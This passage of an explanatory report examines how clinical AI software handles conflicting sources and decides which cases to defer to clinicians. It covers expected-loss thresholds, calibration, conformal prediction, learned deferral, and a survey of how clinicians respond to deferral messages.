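| None | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 97.5% | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 81.1% | 71.4% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points when the incorrect page came before the correct one, although the order should not matter because the evidence is the same. In Han and colleagues' study, between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers changed with the order. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six models, had the lowest rate, and its overall accuracy hardly changed, so a stable average can hide many answers that depend on the order.

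The models' confidence did not reliably reveal the problem. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when the incorrect page came first, with almost complete certainty both times. Adding a correct page before an incorrect one made four of the six models more certain on average, although the evidence had become contradictory.

Designers can't solve this by always putting the best source first. Four of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better when the correct page came second, although for two of them the difference was less than one percentage point. In practice, the software may also be unable to identify the correct source. It could run the question with the sources in both orders and treat a changed answer as a sign of unresolved conflict. This would catch cases like the cholesterol question, but not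 those in which the model follows the wrong source both times.

These tests have a serious limitation as evidence that models choose between conflicting sources without mentioning the conflict. The models could answer only yes or no, so they could not point out that the pages disagreed. The documents were also ordinary web pages, many written much less carefully than a clinical guideline, and most of the models were small. A current model that can write a full answer might well mention the conflict. The studies do show that forcing a single answer hides disagreement between sources, and that the answer may depend on something as irrelevant as page order.

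More realistic material causes problems too. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested models on questions about medicines, using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. When the abstracts contradicted one another, the models' answers matched the wording of reference answers less closely, with the average score falling by 18.2%. The meaning of the answers was less affected. A medically trained model did not consistently do better than general ones.

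Asking a model to look for conflicts is also only a partial solution. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) tested whether models could find contradictory recommendations across guidelines, a common problem for patients with several diseases. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.1 found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. They were better at finding recommendations that repeated each other, presumably because these use similar words.

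The researchers' own system did better by dividing the work. Language models translated each recommendation into a logical statement, and a solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, looked for contradictions. The logical step is exact, and people can inspect it. But the language models made errors in about 20% of their translations, and the solver cannot find a conflict in a recommendation they translated wrongly.

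### Showing both sources and asking

The software can also show the clinician both sources and ask which to use. This avoids a silent error, and it is the only suitable method when the answer isn't in the record. The pneumonia patient, for example, may be able to tell the clinician right away whether she has taken a penicillin since her reaction and, if so, what happened.

The question has to be specific. A message that reads "conflicting allergy data" leaves the doctor to search the chart. A better message would show the allergy entry and the note, with their dates and authors, and suggest asking the patient what the reaction was and whether she has taken amoxicillin since. Links to the original text also help. The researchers who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues particularly liked links from extracted facts to the source passages, because they could check the facts quickly.

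Asking fails when nobody available knows the answer. The woman might remember only that her mother told her to avoid penicillin, and another patient might be too confused to reply. It also fails when the software asks too often. If doctors have to settle every small mismatch, they may start choosing whichever option closes the window fastest, and the record will then show that a doctor resolved the conflict when nobody properly checked it.

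### Three possible outputs

These methods suit different conflicts, so software needs a rule for when to use each. Under one practical rule, the software first checks whether the conflict could change the recommendation. If both versions of a fact lead to the same drug and dose, the doctor doesn't need to choose between them before prescribing. If they lead to different recommendations, the software should take into account how strong the evidence is, how much harm an error could cause and whether somebody could easily check which version is right. It then produces one of three outputs.

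| Output | When to use it | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The conflict cannot change the recommendation, or a rule that the hospital has approved clearly settles it | The recommendation, with the value used and its date, and a link to the other entry |
| Resolved but flagged | The evidence strongly favours one source, but an error would change the recommendation | The recommendation, a short statement of the conflict, both entries with dates and authors, and a way to check |
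| Unresolved | The evidence is too weak, an error could be too harmful, or the choice depends on a judgment that nobody has authorised the software to make | Both entries, what follows from each, and a specific question, with no recommendation on that point |

The conflict between the woman's kidney results counts as resolved. The software should calculate the dose from this morning's result and show that result's value and time beside the dose. It should also alert the doctor to the sharp decline in her kidney function, which is important in itself, but present it as a change in her health rather than a conflict in the data.

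Her allergy is less clear-cut. If the hospital has good reason to believe the 0.9% estimate, the software could recommend a penicillin and flag the conflict, with a prompt to ask her about the reaction before the first dose. If the estimate is nearer 5%, or if the allergy entry is more recent than the amoxicillin course, the software should leave the conflict unresolved until somebody has asked her. The exact cut-off depends on the hospital's confidence thresholds.

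The conflict between the two guidelines remains unresolved until the hospital chooses one. The software can then follow that choice and name the guideline it used. Asking each doctor to choose would be a mistake, because patients with the same illness would receive different drugs depending on who was on duty.

The software can still help with the rest of a decision when one point is unresolved. For example, it could show the doctor the kidney-adjusted dose for each possible antibiotic while leaving the choice of drug open. It should also distinguish conflicts from missing or corrupted inputs, which the FDA's guidance advises developers to disclose as well.

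### Should software ever resolve a conflict silently?

Pissarra and Souza propose a standard that forbids editing the original evidence. A correction becomes a new item linked to the old one, and the software stores its current estimate separately. A reviewer can then reconstruct what the software had estimated on a given day and which evidence it had used. Similarly, Pugh and colleagues say that when a patient reports stopping a drug, this should lead to a clinical assessment, and the software should not simply update its memory.

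The strongest reason for this position is that a clinician can't correct a choice she doesn't know about. If the software ignores the woman's allergy entry and recommends amoxicillin, the doctor may assume the chart contains no allergy. If she had seen the entry, she might have asked one question and learned that the reaction was severe.

The case for leaving some conflicts unflagged is mostly practical. The notes that Kwon and colleagues examined averaged about 21 mismatches each, many of them minor, such as a different time for the same event. Showing a doctor 21 warnings per note would risk alert fatigue. Clinicians also settle small differences in their heads whenever they read a chart, and nobody expects them to report each one.

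Much of this disagreement arises because "silently" can mean either without interrupting the doctor or without keeping a record. Software can avoid interrupting the doctor and still record the conflict, the source it used and the reason. Not interrupting seems reasonable when the conflict could not change the recommendation, which the software can check by calculating the recommendation with each version of the fact. Leaving no record is hard to justify, since storage is cheap and a reviewer may later need to find out why a patient received a particular drug.

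The record also lets the hospital check the rule. Staff can sample the conflicts that the software resolved without a flag and see whether any should have reached a doctor. But this sample would contain only conflicts that the software detected. To find the ones it missed, staff need to read a sample of whole charts, including those in which the software reported no conflict.

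## How does software decide which cases to send to a clinician?

Deferral is worthwhile when a clinician's review is likely to prevent more harm than it costs. For a single case, this depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the software's answer is right
- L, the loss if the patient receives the wrong treatment
- c, the cost of a review, which is mostly the clinician's time
- h, the probability that the clinician gets the case wrong

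If the software answers alone, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If a clinician takes the case, the hospital always pays c and the clinician may still make an error, so the expected loss is c + hL. The software should therefore defer when:

(1 − p)L > c + hL

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 units, a review counts as a loss of 5, and clinicians misjudge 8% of the cases they review. Deferring to a clinician then has an expected loss of 5 + 0.08 × 100 = 13. The software's own decision has a higher expected loss when its chance of error is above 13%, so it should defer when its confidence is below 87%.

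Dividing both sides by L turns the rule into p < 1 − h − c/L, which shows how the threshold changes with the stakes. If the loss from an error is 20 units, the threshold falls to 67%, and if it is 1,000 units, the threshold rises to 91.5%. The threshold can never exceed 92%, because above that level the software makes fewer errors than the clinician. However, a clinician who sees the software's answer and also examines the patient may make fewer errors than either would alone. In that case, h should be the error rate of the combination, which would raise the 92% limit.

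The same rule can set the cut-off for the pneumonia patient's allergy. Suppose a severe reaction counts as a loss of 1,000 units, asking her about her history counts as a loss of 5, and a doctor who has asked still gets the answer wrong 1% of the time. Deferring then has an expected loss of 15 (5 plus 1% of 1,000). If her probability of allergy is 5%, recommending a penicillin has an expected loss of 50, so the software should defer. If the probability is 0.9%, the expected loss is 9, and the software can recommend the drug with a flag.

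### When there are more cases than reviewers

Suppose 200 cases in one day qualify for deferral but staff can review only 120. The expected gain from reviewing a case is the difference between the two sides of the rule, (1 − p)L − c − hL, and staff should review the 120 cases with the largest gains. If L, c and h are the same for every case, these are the cases with the lowest confidence. If they vary, the order can be quite different:

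| Case | Confidence (p) | Loss from an error (L) | Clinician's error rate (h) | Expected gain with c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50 | 8% | 20 − 5 − 4 = 11 |
| B | 80% | 200 | 8% | 40 − 5 − 16 = 19 |
| C | 50% | 100 | 40% | 50 − 5 − 40 = 5 |

Case B should go to a clinician first, even though the software is most confident about it, because an error there would do the most harm. Case C comes last because clinicians find it almost as hard as the software does. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) proposed allocating cases this way, using separate estimates of the algorithm's and the human's chance of error in each case. It found that this improved the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

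Cases usually arrive throughout the day, so the software can't sort all 200 at once, but it can use a stricter threshold. Suppose losses and error rates are the same for every case, and on a typical day the 120th case has an expected gain of 9. Reviewing a less valuable case displaces one with a gain of at least 9, so the cost of a review rises from 5 to 5 + 9 = 14 and the threshold falls from 87% to 78%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) develops this idea for a changing queue, where the cost of a deferral depends on how busy the reviewers are.

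The remaining 80 cases still need a safe default. The software could hold the non-urgent ones until the next day. For urgent cases, it could withhold its recommendation and tell the doctor that nobody has reviewed the case. Releasing the 80 answers as if they had passed the threshold would hide a staffing problem.

### Calibration

The rule works only if p is accurate. Calibration is how closely the software's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If well-calibrated software reports 80% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right.

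Overconfidence leads to too few deferrals. Suppose the software reports 95% confidence in a group of cases but gets only 80% right. With the costs in the first example, the rule keeps these cases because the apparent expected loss is 5, compared with 13 for deferring, but the true expected loss is 20. Underconfidence leads to too many deferrals. If the software reports 80% confidence but is right 95% of the time, the rule sends cases to clinicians even though clinicians get them wrong more often than the software does.

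To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) used this measure to compare two versions of a medical model that reads images. One wrote its answers as text, and the other assigned a probability to each possible answer. The average gap was 13 to 42 percentage points for the text version, depending on the task, and 1 to 9 points for the probability version. The two versions were similarly accurate on most tasks.

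The comparison has some weaknesses. Tang and Chen had to reconstruct the text version's confidence from the probabilities of its words, and the other version received more detailed training. They also tested both versions on data from the same sources as the training data. Still, the results suggest that a language model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its confidence is usable.

Well-calibrated confidence scores can still fail to show which cases need a clinician. Software that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. On chest X-ray findings, Tang and Chen's better-calibrated version separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the text version did. A hospital therefore needs to check both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It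 can often repair calibration by comparing past scores with outcomes and correcting the scores, but this does not improve how they rank cases.

### Uncertainty thresholds

The most direct method is selective prediction, in which a model shows its output only when that output is judged reliable and abstains otherwise. The software calculates a confidence score for each case and sends the case to a clinician if the score is below a threshold, which the developers choose using past cases.

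The score may be the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. Developers can also measure how much answers vary across several trained models or across repeated runs of one model. Repeated runs take a lot of computation when a language model orders tests and reads results over many steps.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, compared a single confidence score with agreement across repeated runs, using the records of 546 emergency admissions to one US hospital. Their system, Decision2Care, works through a patient's record and gives a probability for every option at each step. The comparison system, MIRA-v2, diagnosed each case five times with one of three language models, and its confidence was how much the five diagnoses agreed.

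The two kinds of score separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones about equally well. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, the correct one had the higher score about 83% of the time with Decision2Care and between 83% and 87% of the time with MIRA-v2. For all 546 patients, Decision2Care cost $1.31 and MIRA-v2 cost between $103 and $399.

At a threshold of 70%, Decision2Care kept 269 cases and diagnosed 265 of them correctly (98.5%). It flagged the other 277, which included 67 of its 71 errors. A clinician would review about four flagged cases to find each error. The threshold was chosen to keep about half the cases, not to balance the harm from errors against the work of reviewing cases.

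These results also depend on the mix of patients. Of the 269 cases the system kept, 130 were appendicitis, and the system diagnosed all of those correctly. Its average accuracy for the 21 pneumonia patients was only 46%. It would probably defer far more cases on a ward with many pneumonia patients and few appendicitis patients.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct answer. The software can answer when the set contains a single option and send the case to a clinician otherwise.

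Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the right diagnosis for at least 80% of patients. It takes nine past patients whose diagnoses are known and who were not part of the model's training data. For each one, it records the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis:

95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%

A tenth patient from the same population is equally likely to fall into any of the ten positions in this ranking. She therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight, in which case the model assigns a probability of at least 30% to her correct diagnosis. So the hospital uses 30% as the cut-off and includes every diagnosis that reaches it.

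If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 75% for pneumonia, 15% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot in the lung, the set contains only pneumonia, so the software answers. If the probabilities are 50%, 35% and 15%, the set contains both pneumonia and heart failure, so the case goes to a clinician. A 90% guarantee would lower the cut-off to 10%. Even the first patient's set would then include all three diagnoses, and the software would send cases to a clinician much more often.

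The guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be well calibrated, which is the method's main attraction. But it is easy to read too much into it:

- It does not apply to single-answer sets alone. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have one diagnosis in their set and 40 have several. If the larger sets always include the right diagnosis, the software could be right for only 40 of the 60 patients it answers for and still meet the 80% target.
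- It is an average over patients. If the set contains the right diagnosis for 85% of a group that makes up nine-tenths of patients, and for only 35% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 80%. A hospital can use a separate cut-off for each group, but it needs enough past cases from each.
- It assumes that new patients resemble the past ones. A new scanner or an outbreak of an unusual infection can break this assumption.
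- It takes no account of the clinician. A large set shows that the model's output is ambiguous, but a clinician may be just as unsure.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible samples of past patients. With a sample of only nine patients, the actual rate could be well below 80%, so a real hospital should use hundreds.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a clinician's. Unlike a simple confidence threshold, it can account for the clinician's strengths. When the software is 80% sure about a faint shadow on an X-ray, deferring makes sense if radiologists are usually right about such shadows, but not if they usually miss them.

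For each case, the training data must include the patient's data, the correct answer and a clinician's answer. Ideally, training minimises the total loss over all the cases. A case that the software keeps adds 1 to the loss if the software is wrong and 0 if it is right. A case that it defers to the clinician adds a penalty for the review, plus 1 if the clinician is wrong.

Standard training methods can't minimise this total directly, because it jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a smooth substitute in 2020. Their method adds "defer" to the list of possible diagnoses, and the model divides 100% among all of them. For each training case, the loss is:

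loss = − log P(correct diagnosis) − w × log P(defer)

In the simplest version, w is 1 if the clinician was right about that case and 0 if not. Training therefore increases the probability of "defer" in the kinds of cases clinicians tend to get right. Suppose that in a group of similar cases, the most likely diagnosis is right with probability p and the clinician with probability 1 − h. The loss is lowest when the model assigns probability p/(2 − h) to that diagnosis and (1 − h)/(2 − h) to "defer". With p = 0.70 and h = 0.08, these probabilities are 36% and 48%, so the model defers. It defers whenever the clinician is more likely to be right than the model's top diagnosis, which is the basic rule with a review cost of zero. Developers can lower w to account for the cost of review.

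The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced with Google Research. It works with an existing diagnostic model and does not need to read the image. It uses the model's confidence scores and clinicians' past results to learn which range of scores a clinician should handle. On data from British breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements, CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers. It would also have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. Google DeepMind described these as "hypothetical medical settings" because the study used past readings and did not change any patient's care.

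### Does learned deferral beat a threshold?

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two learned deferral methods with five ways of measuring uncertainty. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed the disease. If a method defers the right images to a clinician, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise as it defers more.

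On images like those in the training data, three of the uncertainty methods behaved this way, including the simplest, which used the model's own output probability. Another, MC dropout, became less accurate as it deferred more. The two learned methods improved at first, but one began to get worse when it deferred about 15% of images and the other at about 40%. Small changes in the cost setting greatly changed how many images they deferred. One had also learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

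The researchers then added blur or random noise to the test images. Blur had little effect on most methods. With noise, only two uncertainty methods kept improving as they deferred more cases, and one of these produced such small uncertainty values that choosing a threshold would be impractical. SWAG was the most promising method overall. It estimates a range of plausible settings for the model and measures how much the model's answers vary across them.

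This is good evidence that learned deferral can be fragile, but not that thresholds are better for a hospital. The comparison scored only the images the software kept, and the learned methods had no data on real clinicians' answers. It therefore did not test the main potential advantage of learned deferral, its ability to use differences between the software's mistakes and the clinician's.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used clinicians' answers. For each case, their system chooses among the AI alone, a clinician alone and a clinician who also sees the AI's output. The third option matters because AI advice helps clinicians in some cases and misleads them in others. They tested the system on three sets of chest X-rays.

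| Dataset | Best single option for all cases | System with two choices (AI or clinician) | System with all three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

In Collab-CXR, the most realistic of the three, radiologists had read 324 X-rays with and without AI assistance. The system sent 38% of decisions to a clinician, with or without the AI's output. The system's gain is surprisingly large, given that the accuracy of the AI alone, the clinician alone, and the clinician with the AI's output differed by less than half a percentage point on average.

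This appears to be because each option was better for different findings. The system reached 97.5% when given only the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, without the image or the AI's answer. A fixed list of who should assess each finding might therefore do as well. A hospital could inspect such a list more easily, but it would not identify the difficult cases of any one finding. The training method with the strongest mathematical guarantees did worse than simpler ones.

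### Asking for more information

When software is uncertain because it lacks a test result, requesting that result may be better than sending the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let three language models choose among giving a diagnosis, requesting one more piece of information and handing the case to a clinician. They created 200 situations by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence on each of 50 invented patients.

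At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. After all the evidence had been revealed, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis for 92% of patients, while Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more information about half of them, although there was none left. The models did not know how much evidence remained, so the difference shows how differently they judged the same facts.

Yang and Wu also compared the questions Qwen chose with questions chosen at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own questions and 57% after random ones, but the difference was statistically uncertain and its diagnoses were not reliably more accurate. Letting Qwen ask questions, rather than only answer or abstain, prevented some errors but also some correct diagnoses. A hospital should therefore test whether a model's questions improve its decisions, not just whether they lead it to answer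 more often.

During a consultation, new information arrives even if the software doesn't request it. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes a small language model trained to follow a conversation between emergency staff and a patient. After every two utterances, the model either waits or names a diagnosis.

The training conversations, most of them synthetic, each had a final diagnosis but no label for when there was enough evidence to make it. The researchers estimated this moment with another model, which produced eight diagnoses at each point in a conversation. They chose the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which at least six of the eight diagnoses were correct at every point until the end. They trained DoC to wait before that point and answer after it.

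A second stage of training rewarded DoC for early, correct and stable diagnoses. A correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4.5, and never giving one lost 1.5. On these points alone, giving a diagnosis scores better on average than never giving one if it has more than about a 55% chance of being right. The penalties the developers chose therefore set a threshold, much as L and c do in the basic rule.

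On 60 transcripts of simulated emergencies, DoC's first diagnosis came after 22% of the conversation on average and was correct 76.7% of the time. Two versions of the same small model that answered once their confidence passed 50% were correct 51.1% and 53.9% of the time, although a higher threshold might have narrowed the gap with DoC. Claude Opus 5, a much larger model that received only instructions, was correct 82.8% of the time. On 69 medical interviews, the figures were 51.2% for DoC and 53.6% for Claude Opus 5.

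A clinician with emergency medical training rated DoC's behaviour as helpful in 35 of the 60 simulated emergencies and harmful in 20. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis, but the clinician also objected to diagnoses that came at the wrong time or changed later. Only one person rated the recorded conversations, and that person could see the correct answers. Still, the ratings show that a system can have a high rate of correct first answers and give a lot of unwelcome advice.

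### What simulated clinicians can show

Most of these studies did not send any deferred case to a clinician who was treating a patient. They filled in the clinician's part in different ways:

| Work | What happened to deferred cases |
|---|---|
| CoDoC | Researchers used clinicians' past decisions |
| Wundram and Baumgartner | Nobody answered them, and only the remaining images counted |
| Sun and colleagues, Collab-CXR | Researchers used radiologists' past readings, combined into one average reader |
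| Sun and colleagues, other two datasets | Unaided readings were real, but the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings were simulated |
| Bao and colleagues | Nobody answered them |
| Yang and Wu | Nobody answered them |

To simulate a reader, Sun and colleagues started with the correct answer and changed it at random, with a different error rate for each finding. This can test whether a system learns which reader is better at which findings. But real clinicians don't make errors at random. They may struggle with the same blurred images as the software, in which case using their average error rate makes deferral look better than it is.

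Decision2Care, for instance, was wrong in about 24% of the 277 cases it flagged, so its expected loss on them was 24 per case in the first example's units. If clinicians get 8% of these cases wrong, deferring to them lowers the expected loss to 13, which is clearly worthwhile. If they get 20% wrong because the cases are harder than usual, the expected loss is 25, slightly worse than keeping the software's answers.

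Past readings are more realistic than random errors, but the clinicians who made them did not know that software had selected the case. Knowing this could make clinicians more careful or less confident, and only a study with real deferrals can measure the effect.

### Confident errors

A threshold can't catch an error that the software makes with high confidence. Four of the 269 cases that Decision2Care retained had wrong diagnoses. Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report, after which the software's confidence rose from 23–47% to 72–85%. Without that report, three of the four diagnoses would have been correct.

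One of the four may not be a real error. The software diagnosed internal bleeding, which was visible on a scan taken the day after the patient's gallbladder operation. The hospital's recorded diagnosis was the gallbladder inflammation that had led to the operation.

Raising the threshold to 86% would have flagged all four, but also many correct diagnoses. Learned deferral may help if the errors follow a pattern. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) describes a task in which a model confidently misdiagnosed many patients. An uncertainty threshold was unusable there, but a learned method that also used uncertainty raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 17%.

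A hospital can also require review for reasons other than low confidence. It might send every recommendation for a particularly dangerous drug to a pharmacist, and have staff check a random sample of the software's confident answers. Checking a sample will catch few individual errors, but it can show whether errors are becoming more common.

### New patients and equipment

When patients or equipment differ from those in its training data, software may be most confident about cases it gets wrong. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried their models on photographs from a camera that had not supplied any training images. None of the models classified these photographs acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. The ordinary change of camera caused a bigger problem than the researchers' artificial blur or noise.

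Other results are more encouraging. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* reports that another Google system kept its advantage over AI alone and clinicians alone across several such changes, and with clinicians whose decisions were not in the training data. These are the developers' own findings, and a hospital can't assume they apply to its scanners and patients. It should run the software on local cases without showing clinicians the results, then check its calibration and deferral rate before relying on either. It should repeat the check after changing the model, the scanner or the laboratory method.

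### Unequal deferral

Software usually has less data on rare diseases and small groups of patients, so its confidence in these cases tends to be lower. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training data. When set to defer 10% of all images, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class.

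That may be desirable if clinicians recognise the rare disease more reliably than the software does. But a skewed selection can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In an experiment with 226 participants who classified pictures of galaxies, those who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who received a balanced mix. The participants were not clinicians and the pictures were not medical images, but the result suggests that h can depend on which cases the software sends.

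Similar imbalances can arise between demographic groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that software using a confidence threshold abstains most often on patients from the smallest subgroups. More deferrals could protect these patients from poor automated answers, or make them wait longer and benefit less from software that works well for everyone else. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that abstention can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, and may even reduce accuracy for the groups already served worst.

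Deferring too few cases can be just as unfair. Suppose the software reports 88% confidence for every patient. It is right for 90% of the majority, who make up nine-tenths of patients, and for 70% of the minority. Its overall accuracy is 88%, so it appears perfectly calibrated, and it never defers if the threshold is 87%. Yet the expected loss for minority patients is 30, more than twice the loss from deferring. Hospitals therefore need to measure calibration, deferral rates, waiting times and final errors separately for each group. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing medical imaging benchmarks do not test fairness, deferral and workload together.

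### Confidence that ignores a source conflict

A model can report high confidence because it has relied on one source and ignored another. In the tests by Han and colleagues described earlier, one model gave opposite answers with almost total confidence depending on which of two conflicting pages came first, so both answers would have passed a confidence threshold.

Bao and colleagues ran a related test in which they replaced the most important test results with normal findings and left the rest of each patient's record unchanged. Decision2Care's confidence fell sharply, as it should when evidence is misleading, and it kept only 4.2% of cases, compared with about half before. But only 84.3% of the diagnoses it kept were correct, compared with 98.5% in the main test, so the same threshold gave less protection against errors. The researchers did not test whether confidence falls when two sources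 openly contradict each other, as the pneumonia patient's allergy entry and old note do.

In her case, a model that relied on the note about amoxicillin might report 99% confidence that a penicillin is safe. If an allergic reaction counts as a loss of 1,000 units and deferral as a loss of 15, the expected loss from giving the penicillin appears to be 10, so the software would not defer. But if the allergy entry means there is actually a 5% chance of a reaction, the expected loss is 50 and the software should defer.

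The software therefore needs a check for conflicts that does not depend on the model's confidence. It can compare the recommendations from each version of the facts, as described earlier. If the conflict remains, the case should go to the doctor, even if the model's confidence is high.

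## What happens when clinicians receive the cases that software sends them?

Most research on deferral assumes that a clinician who receives a case from the software decides it as she would have without the software. This assumption allowed the developers of CoDoC and others to use clinicians' past decisions in place of real deferrals. But a message that the software has declined to answer also gives the clinician information. She may conclude from it that the case is unusually hard, or that the software looked for a disease and did not find it.

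### A test with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption in an online survey of 259 clinicians from nine US states. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians had to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous breathing problem.

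The 45 cases came from real patients at one academic hospital. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), more than one of these, or none. Antibiotics treat pneumonia, diuretics treat heart failure by removing excess fluid, and steroids treat COPD, so every case required three treatment decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's chart to establish the correct diagnoses.

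Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without software. In the other six, a model scored each of the three conditions from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. They first had to confirm they understood that the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

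The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, which a real system cannot do, so the survey did not test a method for spotting errors. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. The paper's main text says they withheld every wrong score, but an appendix says they withheld most of them. The appendix gives an average accuracy of 91% for the other 107, so the researchers probably still showed a few wrong scores.

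The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions with withheld scores. It gives missed treatments as a share of the treatments patients needed, and unnecessary treatments as a share of those they did not need.

| Outcome | No software | Mostly wrong scores shown | Same scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
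| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong scores clearly made treatment decisions worse, and withholding them recovered a little under half of the loss. The remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but this does not show that clinicians recovered fully. The researchers planned the survey to detect a drop of 10 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real drop of seven. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

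That rise is relative to having no software. Clinicians who saw the wrong scores missed almost exactly as many treatments (41%) and gave far more unnecessary ones, so a hospital that already uses such a model would do better to withhold its wrong scores than to show them.

A hospital deciding whether to install the model would also have to consider how much it helps when it is right. On the 107 conditions with mostly correct scores, treatment accuracy was 76% without software and 83% in the group with selective prediction. By a rough average over all 135 scores, that group was about four percentage points more accurate than clinicians working alone, but only with a nearly perfect method for choosing what to withhold.

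### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness is that the researchers had chosen diagnostic accuracy in advance as the primary outcome, not treatment. Accuracy returned almost exactly to its starting level when the software withheld its wrong scores. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the paper does not mark this as statistically significant. The researchers emphasise treatment because it is what affects patients, which is reasonable, but a result from the primary outcome would have been more convincing.

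The cases without software also always came first. If clinicians grew tired or careless, their later answers would have been worse regardless of the software. A third group that worked through all nine cases without software would have controlled for this.

Jabbour and colleagues report in the appendix a fault in how the first three cases were selected. Some participants saw a patient without the model's scores and later saw the same patient with them, so they could have remembered the case. The researchers repeated the analysis without the second appearances and found no effect on the results. They also excluded 13 people who had finished unusually quickly at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training. Neither problem seems serious enough to explain the findings. A larger concern is that participants were answering a survey for a $50 gift card, and no patient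 depended on their answers.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. The diagnoses fit the first explanation fairly well. Withholding scores lowered false diagnoses by seven percentage points and raised missed diagnoses by seven, as one would expect if clinicians had become a little less willing to diagnose a condition, although neither change was statistically significant.

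Experience with decision support tools may also matter. When the software deferred, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because the groups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. These results do not show that training helps, but they are a good reason to test whether it does.

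### Is deferral a safety mechanism?

Some researchers regard deferral as a primary protection against errors by clinical software. Azad, Krumholz and Saria call it a "first-class safety mechanism" in a 2026 article that Jabbour and colleagues quote. The argument is that clinicians keep full control of the cases where the software is least reliable, and wrong advice can't mislead them because the software doesn't show it.

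The survey partly supports this, since withholding wrong scores removed the extra unnecessary treatments. But it did not remove the extra missed treatments, which may do more harm than unnecessary ones in respiratory failure. It is therefore a mistake to count a deferred case as safe. The deferral rule should use the error rate of clinicians who have seen the deferral message. In this survey, that would make the rate 45% instead of 38%, if the difference is real.

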